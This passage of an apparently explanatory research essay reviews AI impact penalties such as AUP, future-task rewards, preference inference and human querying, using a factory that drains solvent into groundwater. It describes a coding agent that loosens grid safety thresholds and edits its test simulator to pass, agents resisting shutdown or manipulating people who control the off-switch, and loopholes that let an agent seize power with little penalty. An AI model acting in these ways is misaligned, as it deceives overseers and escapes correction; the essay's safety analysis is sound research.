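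Another example from AXRP shows why the description of the world matters. If each game-over screen in the video game *Pac-Man* shows the final board, a game can end in thousands of ways. Most reward functions then favour staying alive, because dying early leads to only one of these endings. If every game ends with the same blank screen, Turner said, agents that maximise average reward no longer necessarily tend to stay alive. The rules and the ghosts are the same in both versions. This counts against the claim that a penalty on power works however the agent describes the world, at least if the penalty uses the formal definition of power.

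The theorems also don't show that one agent's power comes at the expense of another's, which the conjecture requires. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies tend to disempower others. On AXRP, Turner described early work on games in which the players' payoffs always add up to a constant. For example, two bad chess players can both have the power to win, because each could beat the other by playing perfectly. As they improve, their total power falls, until each is already playing as well as possible against the other.

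Filan objected that in much of life, people can gain power without taking it from others. Someone who invents the computer and sells it gains new abilities, and so do the buyers. Turner had no formal result for such cases. He expected that people already compete hard for power, so most of the straightforward ways for an AI to gain it would involve taking it from them.

### Does AUP penalise gains in power?

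The penalty in AUP covers changes in power, but it also covers changes that leave power the same. For each auxiliary goal i, let Δᵢ be the difference between the Q-value of an action and the Q-value of the no-op. Averaging over the goals gives

E[|Δᵢ|] ≥ |E[Δᵢ]|.

The left side is the average penalty, and the right side is the size of the change in the agent's average ability. If the agent's ability rises by 3 for one goal and falls by 3 for another, its average ability doesn't change but the average penalty is 3. If its ability rises by 3 for both, both sides are 3. An agent therefore can't change its average ability without incurring an average penalty at least as large as the change.

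When the rewards of all states are independent and have the same distribution, it follows from the definition of power that the expected penalty is at least

(γ²/(1 − γ)) · |change in power|,

where the change compares the next state after the action with the next state after the no-op. With a discount factor of 0.996, the factor in front is 248. Suppose doing nothing leads to a permanent shutdown, with a power of 0.5, and resisting leads to a state with a power of 0.9. Resisting then brings an expected penalty of at least 99.

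This looks like strong protection, but a gain that the agent could still make one step later counts only as a delay, as in the vase example. If the no-op leaves the state unchanged, it is worth R(s) + γV(s), and no action is worth more than V(s). For a goal with rewards between 0 and 1, the gain from acting at once is therefore at most

(1 − γ)V(s) − R(s) ≤ 1.

If an agent could seize every power station on Earth either now or one step later, the penalty for what it gained by seizing them would be at most 1 per goal, about the same as for three ordinary moves in the house example.

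The definition of power has the same weakness. Power measures what an agent could do if it acted optimally, so an agent one step away from taking over already has almost as much power as one that has taken over. Most people would see an enormous difference between the two. Longer rollouts help only if the opportunity disappears while the agent waits in the simulation.

Turner's idealised agent doesn't have this problem, because he leaves the measure of power open. On AXRP, he said it might be possible to penalise an agent for becoming much more able to achieve its main goal without penalising it for achieving that goal. But he leaned towards thinking that utility maximisation offered no clean way to stop an agent from wanting power.

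### Harm that needs no power

Even a perfect limit on power would not prevent a slow leak, such as the solvent that drains into the groundwater under the factory. The leak gives the agent no new abilities, and it takes none away if nobody reacts and the factory gets its water elsewhere.

The conjecture was not meant to cover such harm, because a single leak is rarely a catastrophe. But small harms can add up. In one of the two scenarios that open Turner's thesis, thousands of narrow machine-learning systems compete for people's attention and resources, and nobody can easily remove them. Humanity effectively loses control of the future, although no single system takes over. This could happen even if every system stayed within a limit on its power.

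A larger disaster can also happen without any gain in power. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on keeping the number of outages low and on whether the software passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the software still passes. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout, and the agent needs only the access its job already gives it.

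AUP might still detect this danger, because it also penalises the agent for losing ability. If the agent runs on electricity from the same grid and can predict the blackout, almost every auxiliary goal becomes less attainable. If the agent has its own generator, it might lose very little.

### Power that the model leaves out

Suppose an office assistant's model covers only calendars and meeting rooms. While booking a room, the assistant can also download a file containing an administrator's password. The model contains nothing about passwords, so booking the room has the same modelled effect whether or not the assistant downloads the file. The penalty is therefore also the same, by the equality proof for the solvent tank's two outlets.

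However, an assistant that plans with this model can't deliberately use the password, because it can't predict what the password would open. Turner made the general point on AXRP that an agent won't seek power if it can't conceive of plans for gaining it. By contrast, an agent can ruin groundwater without having any concept of it. Leaving something out of the model is therefore less dangerous if the only concern is power-seeking.

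This reassurance depends on the agent using the same model to plan and to calculate the penalty. In SafeLife, the auxiliary goals were based on a less detailed view of the game than the agent had. If the office assistant planned with a model that included passwords but calculated its penalty with one that didn't, it could collect passwords without penalty.

A later update can cause the same problem. If engineers add passwords to the model after the download, the assistant has them whether it acts or does nothing, so it gets no penalty for keeping them. If it can use the passwords at any time, using them now instead of one step later also brings only a small penalty. Armstrong also found that the penalty does not necessarily constrain an agent that acts through another system.

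### The agent's abilities and people's

Turner tells a story in which one person takes over another's settlement, fortifies it and hires guards. The new owner can farm the land, or leave and let the previous owner have it back, while the previous owner can do neither. Someone with power can help others get what they want but won't necessarily do so.

People can also lose abilities when the agent gains none. Suppose a warehouse robot replaces every printed shelf label with a code that only it can read. It can still fetch any item, and it could put the old labels back, so its ability to pursue goals about the stock hardly changes. But the staff can no longer find anything without it. They lose little while the robot works and follows their instructions, but if it breaks down, they can't use the warehouse.

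One critic told Turner that power-seeking becomes catastrophic mainly when two agents with different goals share an environment, so a theory of power-seeking needs a model with at least two players. Turner replied that the simplest workable design shouldn't need to account for other agents' power, as long as the AI didn't gain much power itself. Limiting the AI's own power may stop it from seizing the warehouse, but it wouldn't protect the labels.

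### Two purposes

In the same discussion, Turner distinguished two purposes of impact measures: stopping a highly capable AI from seeking power with catastrophic results, and penalising unwanted side effects, such as broken vases. He mostly works on the first because he thinks the second is hopeless without it, at least for superhuman agents.

He concedes that cases like the distant vases call for some semantic structure, but only for the second purpose, and even there he thinks designers can get a long way without it. He expects that a clean solution to the first problem, if there is one, will need no semantic structure.

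Vases and groundwater both fall under the second purpose. If AUP prevented every seizure of power, people would keep enough control to pursue the values that nobody wrote down. They could, for example, test their wells and change how the factory disposes of its solvent. That would be very valuable, but it is weaker than the protection random goals originally seemed to offer, which was that the agent itself would spare things nobody had told it about. The difference can be decisive when a loss is irreversible, because people may still be in control when they find the damage but be unable to repair it.

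### Turner's later doubts

By 2021, Turner had become less hopeful about using AUP on very advanced systems. On AXRP, he imagined a knob that controls how much impact an AI can have. Even if the knob worked, competition would push companies to turn it up a little further. Many companies would decide independently, so one that turned it too far could cause a disaster even if the others were careful.

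Turner also worried about inner alignment, which means making sure training produces an agent with the intended goal. AUP changes the reward function, but the trained agent may learn to pursue something else. Turner considered this problem more pressing than finding the right reward. He also wouldn't call a sufficiently capable AUP agent corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction. AUP may discourage the agent from resisting its off-switch, but may not discourage it from manipulating the people who control the switch unless manipulation would bring it more power.

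In his 2022 thesis, Turner treats limiting an agent's impact and understanding why agents seek power as separate problems. He offers AUP for limiting impact, and writes that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

He has since gone further and called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifications of an agent's goals. He argues that rewards determine how strongly training reinforces particular behaviour, and that the agent need not want the rewards themselves. A penalty for gaining power would then affect what the agent learns without necessarily giving it the goal of staying weak. This is a serious problem for arguments that rely on the idealised agent, which by definition pursues its reward and penalty. It matters less for the SafeLife results, which concern what trained agents did, whatever their goals.

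### Limiting capability instead

Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about caution without relying on power. In their model, a designer fixes a proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment. The true reward depends only on outcomes, and catastrophe is defined by comparison with two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, an untrained humanoid robot will probably just fall over.
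- The primordial value is the best expected result when an agent knows its environment and optimises a reward function that contains no information about those wishes.

The primordial value is assumed to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value, because a superintelligent robot that pursued an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world beyond recognition. A catastrophe is a result whose value falls below some threshold between the two.

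Their first theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) · d(v, ε).

For each outcome, take the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over possible environments; p is the largest of these averages. The threshold is v, and ε is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The function d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probabilities differ, and it grows as ε approaches zero. The factor 1/p arises because the agent may be unable to reach the first few safe outcomes that the proxy favours. If each outcome is attainable in one environment in a million, the proxy has to identify roughly a million safe outcomes.

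With v at 0.5, ε at 0.01 and p at one in a million, d is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which designers could easily supply. Even if ε were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the minimum would be only about 21 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect a prohibitive amount, because specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes, but d depends on how rare good outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. The real requirement could be much higher than the minimum, but the theorem alone doesn't show that it is.

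The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, a limitation Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. In reality, the agent would learn something about many outcomes from a single sentence about keeping a vase intact. A second theorem allows outcomes in the same group to share a reward, but it still assumes that the groups are independent of one another.

Another theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, supports limits on capability. It concerns an agent that optimises its proxy but incurs a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. Provided that the uninformed policies aren't always equally good, some proxy and penalty setting will give a better result than the contemporary value, however little information the designer can provide. The theorem guarantees that a good setting exists but gives no method for finding it, so Turner's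 worry about the knob applies here too.

Developers limit language models in a similar way when they keep a model close to its original version during further training or stop the training early. Marklund and colleagues also suggest that an agent could keep learning what people want while it works, much as the designers in Turner's repeated game keep correcting the reward.

All of this assumes that an agent that knows nothing is harmless. The assumption is reasonable for the energy grid, where random changes to the software would probably not pass review. It fails for the solvent tank, because an agent that chose between the two outlets at random would probably ruin the groundwater within a few steps.

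## What could make the penalty respond to things the model omits?

A limit on the agent's power won't protect groundwater that its model leaves out, and neither will random goals drawn over that model. Researchers have proposed several replacements for random goals. Some only change how much weight the agent gives to variables already in its model, so they may save the vase but not the groundwater. Others use information from outside the model, usually from people.

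### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it later. The paper's agent therefore earns an auxiliary reward for remaining able to do future tasks. Each future task is to reach one state of the model, and all states are equally likely. As in relative reachability, a task that would take N steps is worth γ^N. When the agent finishes its current task, it receives the average value of the future tasks, multiplied by a weight β.

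These goals avoid the dilution in the house example, where a random goal nearly always had a good substitute for the states lost with the vase. A task that requires one exact state has no substitute, so breaking the vase rules out half of the future tasks, however large the house is. But if the model records whether a speck of dust has moved, permanently moving the speck would also rule out half of them.

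The basic version gives the agent a reason to interfere. In the conveyor-belt restaurant, the agent takes the sushi from the customer, because tasks that involve the sushi become impossible once someone has eaten it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start, and give credit for a task only once both have completed it. In deterministic environments, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

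They tested the method in small gridworlds. In the Box environment the agent has to push a box out of its way, and in the two puzzles it collects coins that lie behind boxes. The table shows the average number of harmful acts per episode:

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
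| Future tasks, without comparison | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with comparison | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with comparison, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Rewarding only a return to the start fails in the last three environments because the task makes a return impossible. The agent then loses no further reward by pushing a box into a corner. Future tasks still give it a reason to be careful. The largest puzzle required a neural network, though, which was less reliable.

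At the factory, however, future tasks are no better than random goals. If production stays constant, the model has two states, a full tank and an empty one. After the agent has emptied the tank, the task of having an empty tank is worth 1 and that of having a full one is worth 0.9, so the average is 0.95 whichever outlet the agent used. Adding the groundwater to the model gives it four states. The agent can still reach all four, in zero to three steps, after a truck has taken the solvent away, but it can't reach the two with clean groundwater after draining the solvent into the ground.

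| Model | Average after truck | Average after ground | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without groundwater | 0.95 | 0.95 | ground at every β |
| With groundwater | 0.86 | 0.48 | truck for β between about 0.26 and 21 |

Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β that still lets the agent complete its task. This rule makes the agent choose the truck if the model includes groundwater, but if the model omits groundwater, the agent avoids the fee of 0.1 whatever β is.

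### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

An agent that values future tasks treats contaminated groundwater as a goal equal to clean groundwater. Rohin Shah doubted that a penalty could ignore human values and still be safe and useful, and he worked with others on a way to find out which of two states people prefer. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out that people have usually been acting in an environment before a robot arrives. If a vase in the middle of the room is still intact, they have probably been taking care not to break it.

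The algorithm describes each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and gives each feature a weight. It assumes that a person, Alice, has acted for some number of steps and has usually preferred better actions to worse ones. It then searches for the weights that make the present state most likely, considering every past that could have led to it. The robot adds the resulting reward to the one its designers wrote.

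For example, suppose that someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 20 per cent chance of breaking it each time she crosses the room, and someone who does care never breaks it. If she doesn't care, the vase has a 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, chance of surviving ten crossings. A robot that started with even odds and finds the vase intact after ten crossings should be about 90 per cent sure that she cares. If her route never went near the vase, its survival isn't evidence either way.

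The second case caused the method's one failure in the main tests. In a room where the vase was far from Alice's route, the robot broke the vase, while an agent using relative reachability walked around it. The robot succeeded when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase. In other tests, the robot did things that an agent using relative reachability couldn't. It harvested apples without instructions because it found two apples in a basket. It also used up a battery to keep a toy train running, although relative reachability counts using up the battery as damage.

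The algorithm needs a known transition function and hand-coded features. If no feature describes groundwater, the algorithm cannot infer a weight for it. Even a suitable feature might not be enough. Shah and colleagues give the example of atmospheric oxygen, which people want but which is there regardless of what they do. Their method would not infer that preference, and would have the same trouble with an aquifer that nobody has had a chance to pollute.

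*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-coded features with ones a neural network learns. Its agent could reproduce a particular skill in a physics simulator after seeing a single state from a skilled performance. Learned features could capture something no engineer had thought of, but only if it affects what the agent observes.

At the factory, the past does contain a clue. People have always paid 0.1 for the truck, although the ground outlet was free. Suppose the engineers add a count of truck trips to the model, and it stands at 20, with no use of the ground outlet. In a simplified version of the calculation, each emptying is a separate choice, and the probability of choosing the truck is

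1 / (1 + e^−(w − 0.1)),

where w is the value that people place on a trip. If the robot starts with a standard normal distribution over w, its best estimate after 20 trips is about 2.2. It will therefore use the truck, even though its model still has no groundwater.

This improvement comes from the records. But the robot has inferred that people value truck trips, not that they want clean water. Each trip is worth 2.1 to it after the fee, so it has a reason to refill the tank and order another. It would also assign value to a trip in which the truck emptied its load into a river.

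### Preserving what other people can achieve

The warehouse robot that replaced the printed labels kept its own abilities but left the staff unable to find anything. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, address this kind of harm directly. When their agent finishes its task in a state s, it receives an extra reward of

α · Σ P(V) · V(s),

apart from discounting. Each V is a value function, which gives the reward that some other agent could expect from s onwards. P(V) is the probability of that value function, and α sets how much the agent cares about others. A variant of the formula counts only losses to others, and another counts only the outcome for whoever would be worst off.

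In one experiment, two agents share a workshop with a single key, which both need in order to build a box. Only the first agent learns. In this version, it receives a share of the other agent's reward while both are working:

| Weight on the other agent | First agent's behaviour | Reward of first agent | Reward of second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
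| Above 1 | lets the other agent go first | −33 | −25 |

By returning the key, the first agent loses 1 and the second avoids losing 90, which explains the first threshold. An agent that preserved only its own abilities would have no reason to return a key it could still use.

This method would probably save the warehouse labels, if the model includes them. It wouldn't save the groundwater, because each value function assigns numbers only to the model's states, and both outlets lead to the same state. The neighbours' value function therefore gives both outlets the same number. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues want agents to consider natural processes too, and mention waterways. But a waterway's condition can't change the reward unless the waterway appears in the model's states.

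They acknowledge that they haven't worked out how to obtain realistic value functions, and suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. Crowdsourcing is the most promising for omitted variables. If an engineer asks the neighbours what they plan to do next year, one of them may mention watering the garden from the well. The engineer can then add the well to the model, which calculations using only the tank and production would not have revealed.

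### Asking about side effects

An agent can also ask people questions itself. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) divides the features of a model into those the agent may change, those it must leave alone and those it doesn't know whether it may change. The agent leaves the unknown features alone until it has permission to change them. If this rules out every good plan, it asks the user.

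Asking about everything would be too tedious for the user, so Zhang and colleagues first discard features that no optimal plan would change, whatever the answers to the other questions. In their example, a robot that has to turn off a switch may need to ask about a carpet, two boxes and a door on its possible routes, but not about a third box and another door that no good route involves.

The agent then chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose it can ask only one question, and crossing the carpet would save ten minutes while moving a box would save six. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits but the box isn't, and the agent misses a saving of six minutes. If it asks about the box, it could miss a saving of ten, so it should ask about the carpet. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*,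 Zhang, Durfee and Singh look for the fewest questions an agent needs to ask to either find a safe plan or prove that there is none.

The agent's caution and its questions both depend on the list of features. Zhang and colleagues assume that the agent knows the complete model and lacks only the user's permission. At the factory, the agent could ask whether it may change the level in the tank. If the manager, thinking of the truck, says yes, the agent opens the ground outlet. The answer "yes, but only by truck" would supply the missing information, but the method accepts only a yes or no for each feature.

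Lindner and colleagues, who reviewed impact penalties, suggest a different reason to ask. Designers could treat a high penalty as a sign that the agent needs feedback, instead of subtracting it from the agent's reward. At the factory, emptying the tank through either outlet carries an AUP penalty of 0.33. If that is enough to prompt a question, the agent will ask about both outlets, and a manager who knows where the pipe leads can forbid the ground outlet. However, the agent would never ask about the unmodelled drum of solvent in the yard, because pouring it out carries no penalty.

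### Learning from feedback

Feedback can also concern features that the model lacks. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) deals with agents that are unaware of the damage they do. In its example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because the robot's model omits this effect. The paper proposes two remedies, learning from the user's feedback and shaping the environment, which here might mean rolling up the rug before the robot starts.

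Lindner and colleagues describe related work in which Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein learn a separate reward function that penalises side effects. The agent minimises this penalty while staying close to the best plan for its task. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also describes learning a penalty from people, and notes that their feedback can include demonstrations, corrections, critiques and facial expressions.

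Suppose a factory inspector sees solvent running onto the gravel and objects. The agent learns a penalty of 2 for opening the ground outlet when the tank is full. Opening it is now worth −1 instead of 1, so the agent uses the truck, which is still worth 0.9. The earlier proof that both outlets receive the same penalty doesn't apply, because the new penalty depends on the action as well as the model state. The penalty differs between the two actions because the inspector knows about the groundwater.

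But the agent has learned to avoid only one pipe, and may still run a hose over the fence. If the inspector's objection leads an engineer to add groundwater to the model, the agent will avoid the hose too. Conflicting feedback could also prompt an engineer to extend the model. If the pipe leads to a treatment plant on weekdays and into the ground at weekends, the inspector will sometimes accept and sometimes reject what looks to the agent like the same action in the same state. Such conflicts suggest that people can see a variable the model lacks.

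All of this takes people's time and depends on what they notice. If the inspector watches one emptying in 20, chosen at random, the agent will use the ground outlet 20 times on average before anyone objects, and the first use ruins the groundwater. Even an inspector who is always present may see nothing wrong if the pipe runs underground. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* defines negative side effects as immediate, which would exclude an illness that appears years later. If the harm is irreversible, people have to give feedback on a plan or in a simulation before the agent acts.

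Overman and Bayati's May 2026 paper keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the auxiliary Q-values with scores from evaluators chosen for oversight.

### Revising the model after a surprise

An agent might also discover for itself that its model is incomplete. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study how a decision-maker revises causal beliefs when the world doesn't behave as expected. In their framework, a causal model is a set of equations that determine some variables from others. The decision-maker assigns probabilities to several such models, chooses the action that looks best and observes the result.

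The main example is a story about colonial India, where a governor offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The governor's model omits breeding. He expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he introduces the bounty and gets −5. None of the models he considered possible can explain this result, so he switches to one that includes breeding and withdraws the bounty.

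This looks like what the factory's agent needs, but the framework doesn't show how to find a missing variable. Breeding is one of the variables from the start, and the governor just ignores it. His switch to the correct model follows from a rule that Halpern and colleagues specify in advance. They describe the rule as the analyst's account of how he will behave, not as something he believes. An engineer who wanted the agent to adopt a model with groundwater after a surprise would have to write that model beforehand.

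The agent also needs to observe something its model didn't predict before it will revise the model. Halpern and colleagues imagine a tribe that prays before dawn every day because it believes that the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, so the tribe keeps its belief. If the contaminated groundwater also cools the factory, the production line will eventually stop, which the agent's model didn't predict. If only the neighbours use that water, the tank empties as predicted each time and the agent has no reason to revise its model. Even unexpected results needn't lead the agent to a correct model. In another of Halpern and colleagues' examples, the decision-maker switches between two wrong models forever.

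One extension is more promising, although Halpern and colleagues developed it for a different purpose. It describes someone who knows that her models may be incomplete but can't say how. She values an action a at

ξ(a) · v + (1 − ξ(a)) · (the value according to her models),

where ξ(a) is the probability she gives to a result that none of her models can explain, and v is the value she expects such a discovery to have. They use this to describe when people try something just to learn from it.

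With a negative v, the same formula could make an agent cautious. Suppose v is −10, and the chance of something unforeseen is 0.1 per cent for the truck, which the factory has used for years, and 2 per cent for the ground outlet, which it has never used. The truck is then worth about 0.89 and the ground outlet 0.78, so the agent chooses the truck, even though nobody has mentioned groundwater or put it in the model. A v of +10 would make the agent curious instead, and it would choose the ground outlet.

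The protection comes from a general distrust of unfamiliar actions, so the agent would be as wary of a clean new disposal method as of a harmful one. It would also trust a familiar method that had been doing unnoticed damage for decades. Someone also has to supply the probabilities, and past experience is a reasonable source only if people were watching for the right kind of harm.

### What remains after the variable is in the model

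Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. Suppose one reaction releases 10 kilograms of a toxic substance and another releases 30 kilograms of oxygen. The toxic reaction gets the smaller penalty. A larger λ doesn't help, since it only makes the plant more likely to shut down. Even if the model recorded which substance is which, the penalty would still count a kilogram of either as equally bad.

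Designers could correct this with auxiliary goals that reflect how harmful each substance is. Lindner and colleagues consider choosing such goals an open problem, because designers can get them wrong in the same way as the original reward. The enlarged factory model used random goals, so designers didn't have to choose them. The random goals worked because contaminating the groundwater was the only permanent change the agent could make.

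Starting with a high λ and lowering it gradually can also fail. Lindner and colleagues warn that if the range of safe λ values is narrow, a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm.

Advanced systems pose a further difficulty because they may do better if they can change the features they use to describe the world. Designers would then no longer control how detailed the description is. An agent that worked out where the ground outlet leads could add groundwater to its model without an engineer's help. But it might also add the position of every grain of gravel, and random goals over the new model would then depend mostly on the gravel.
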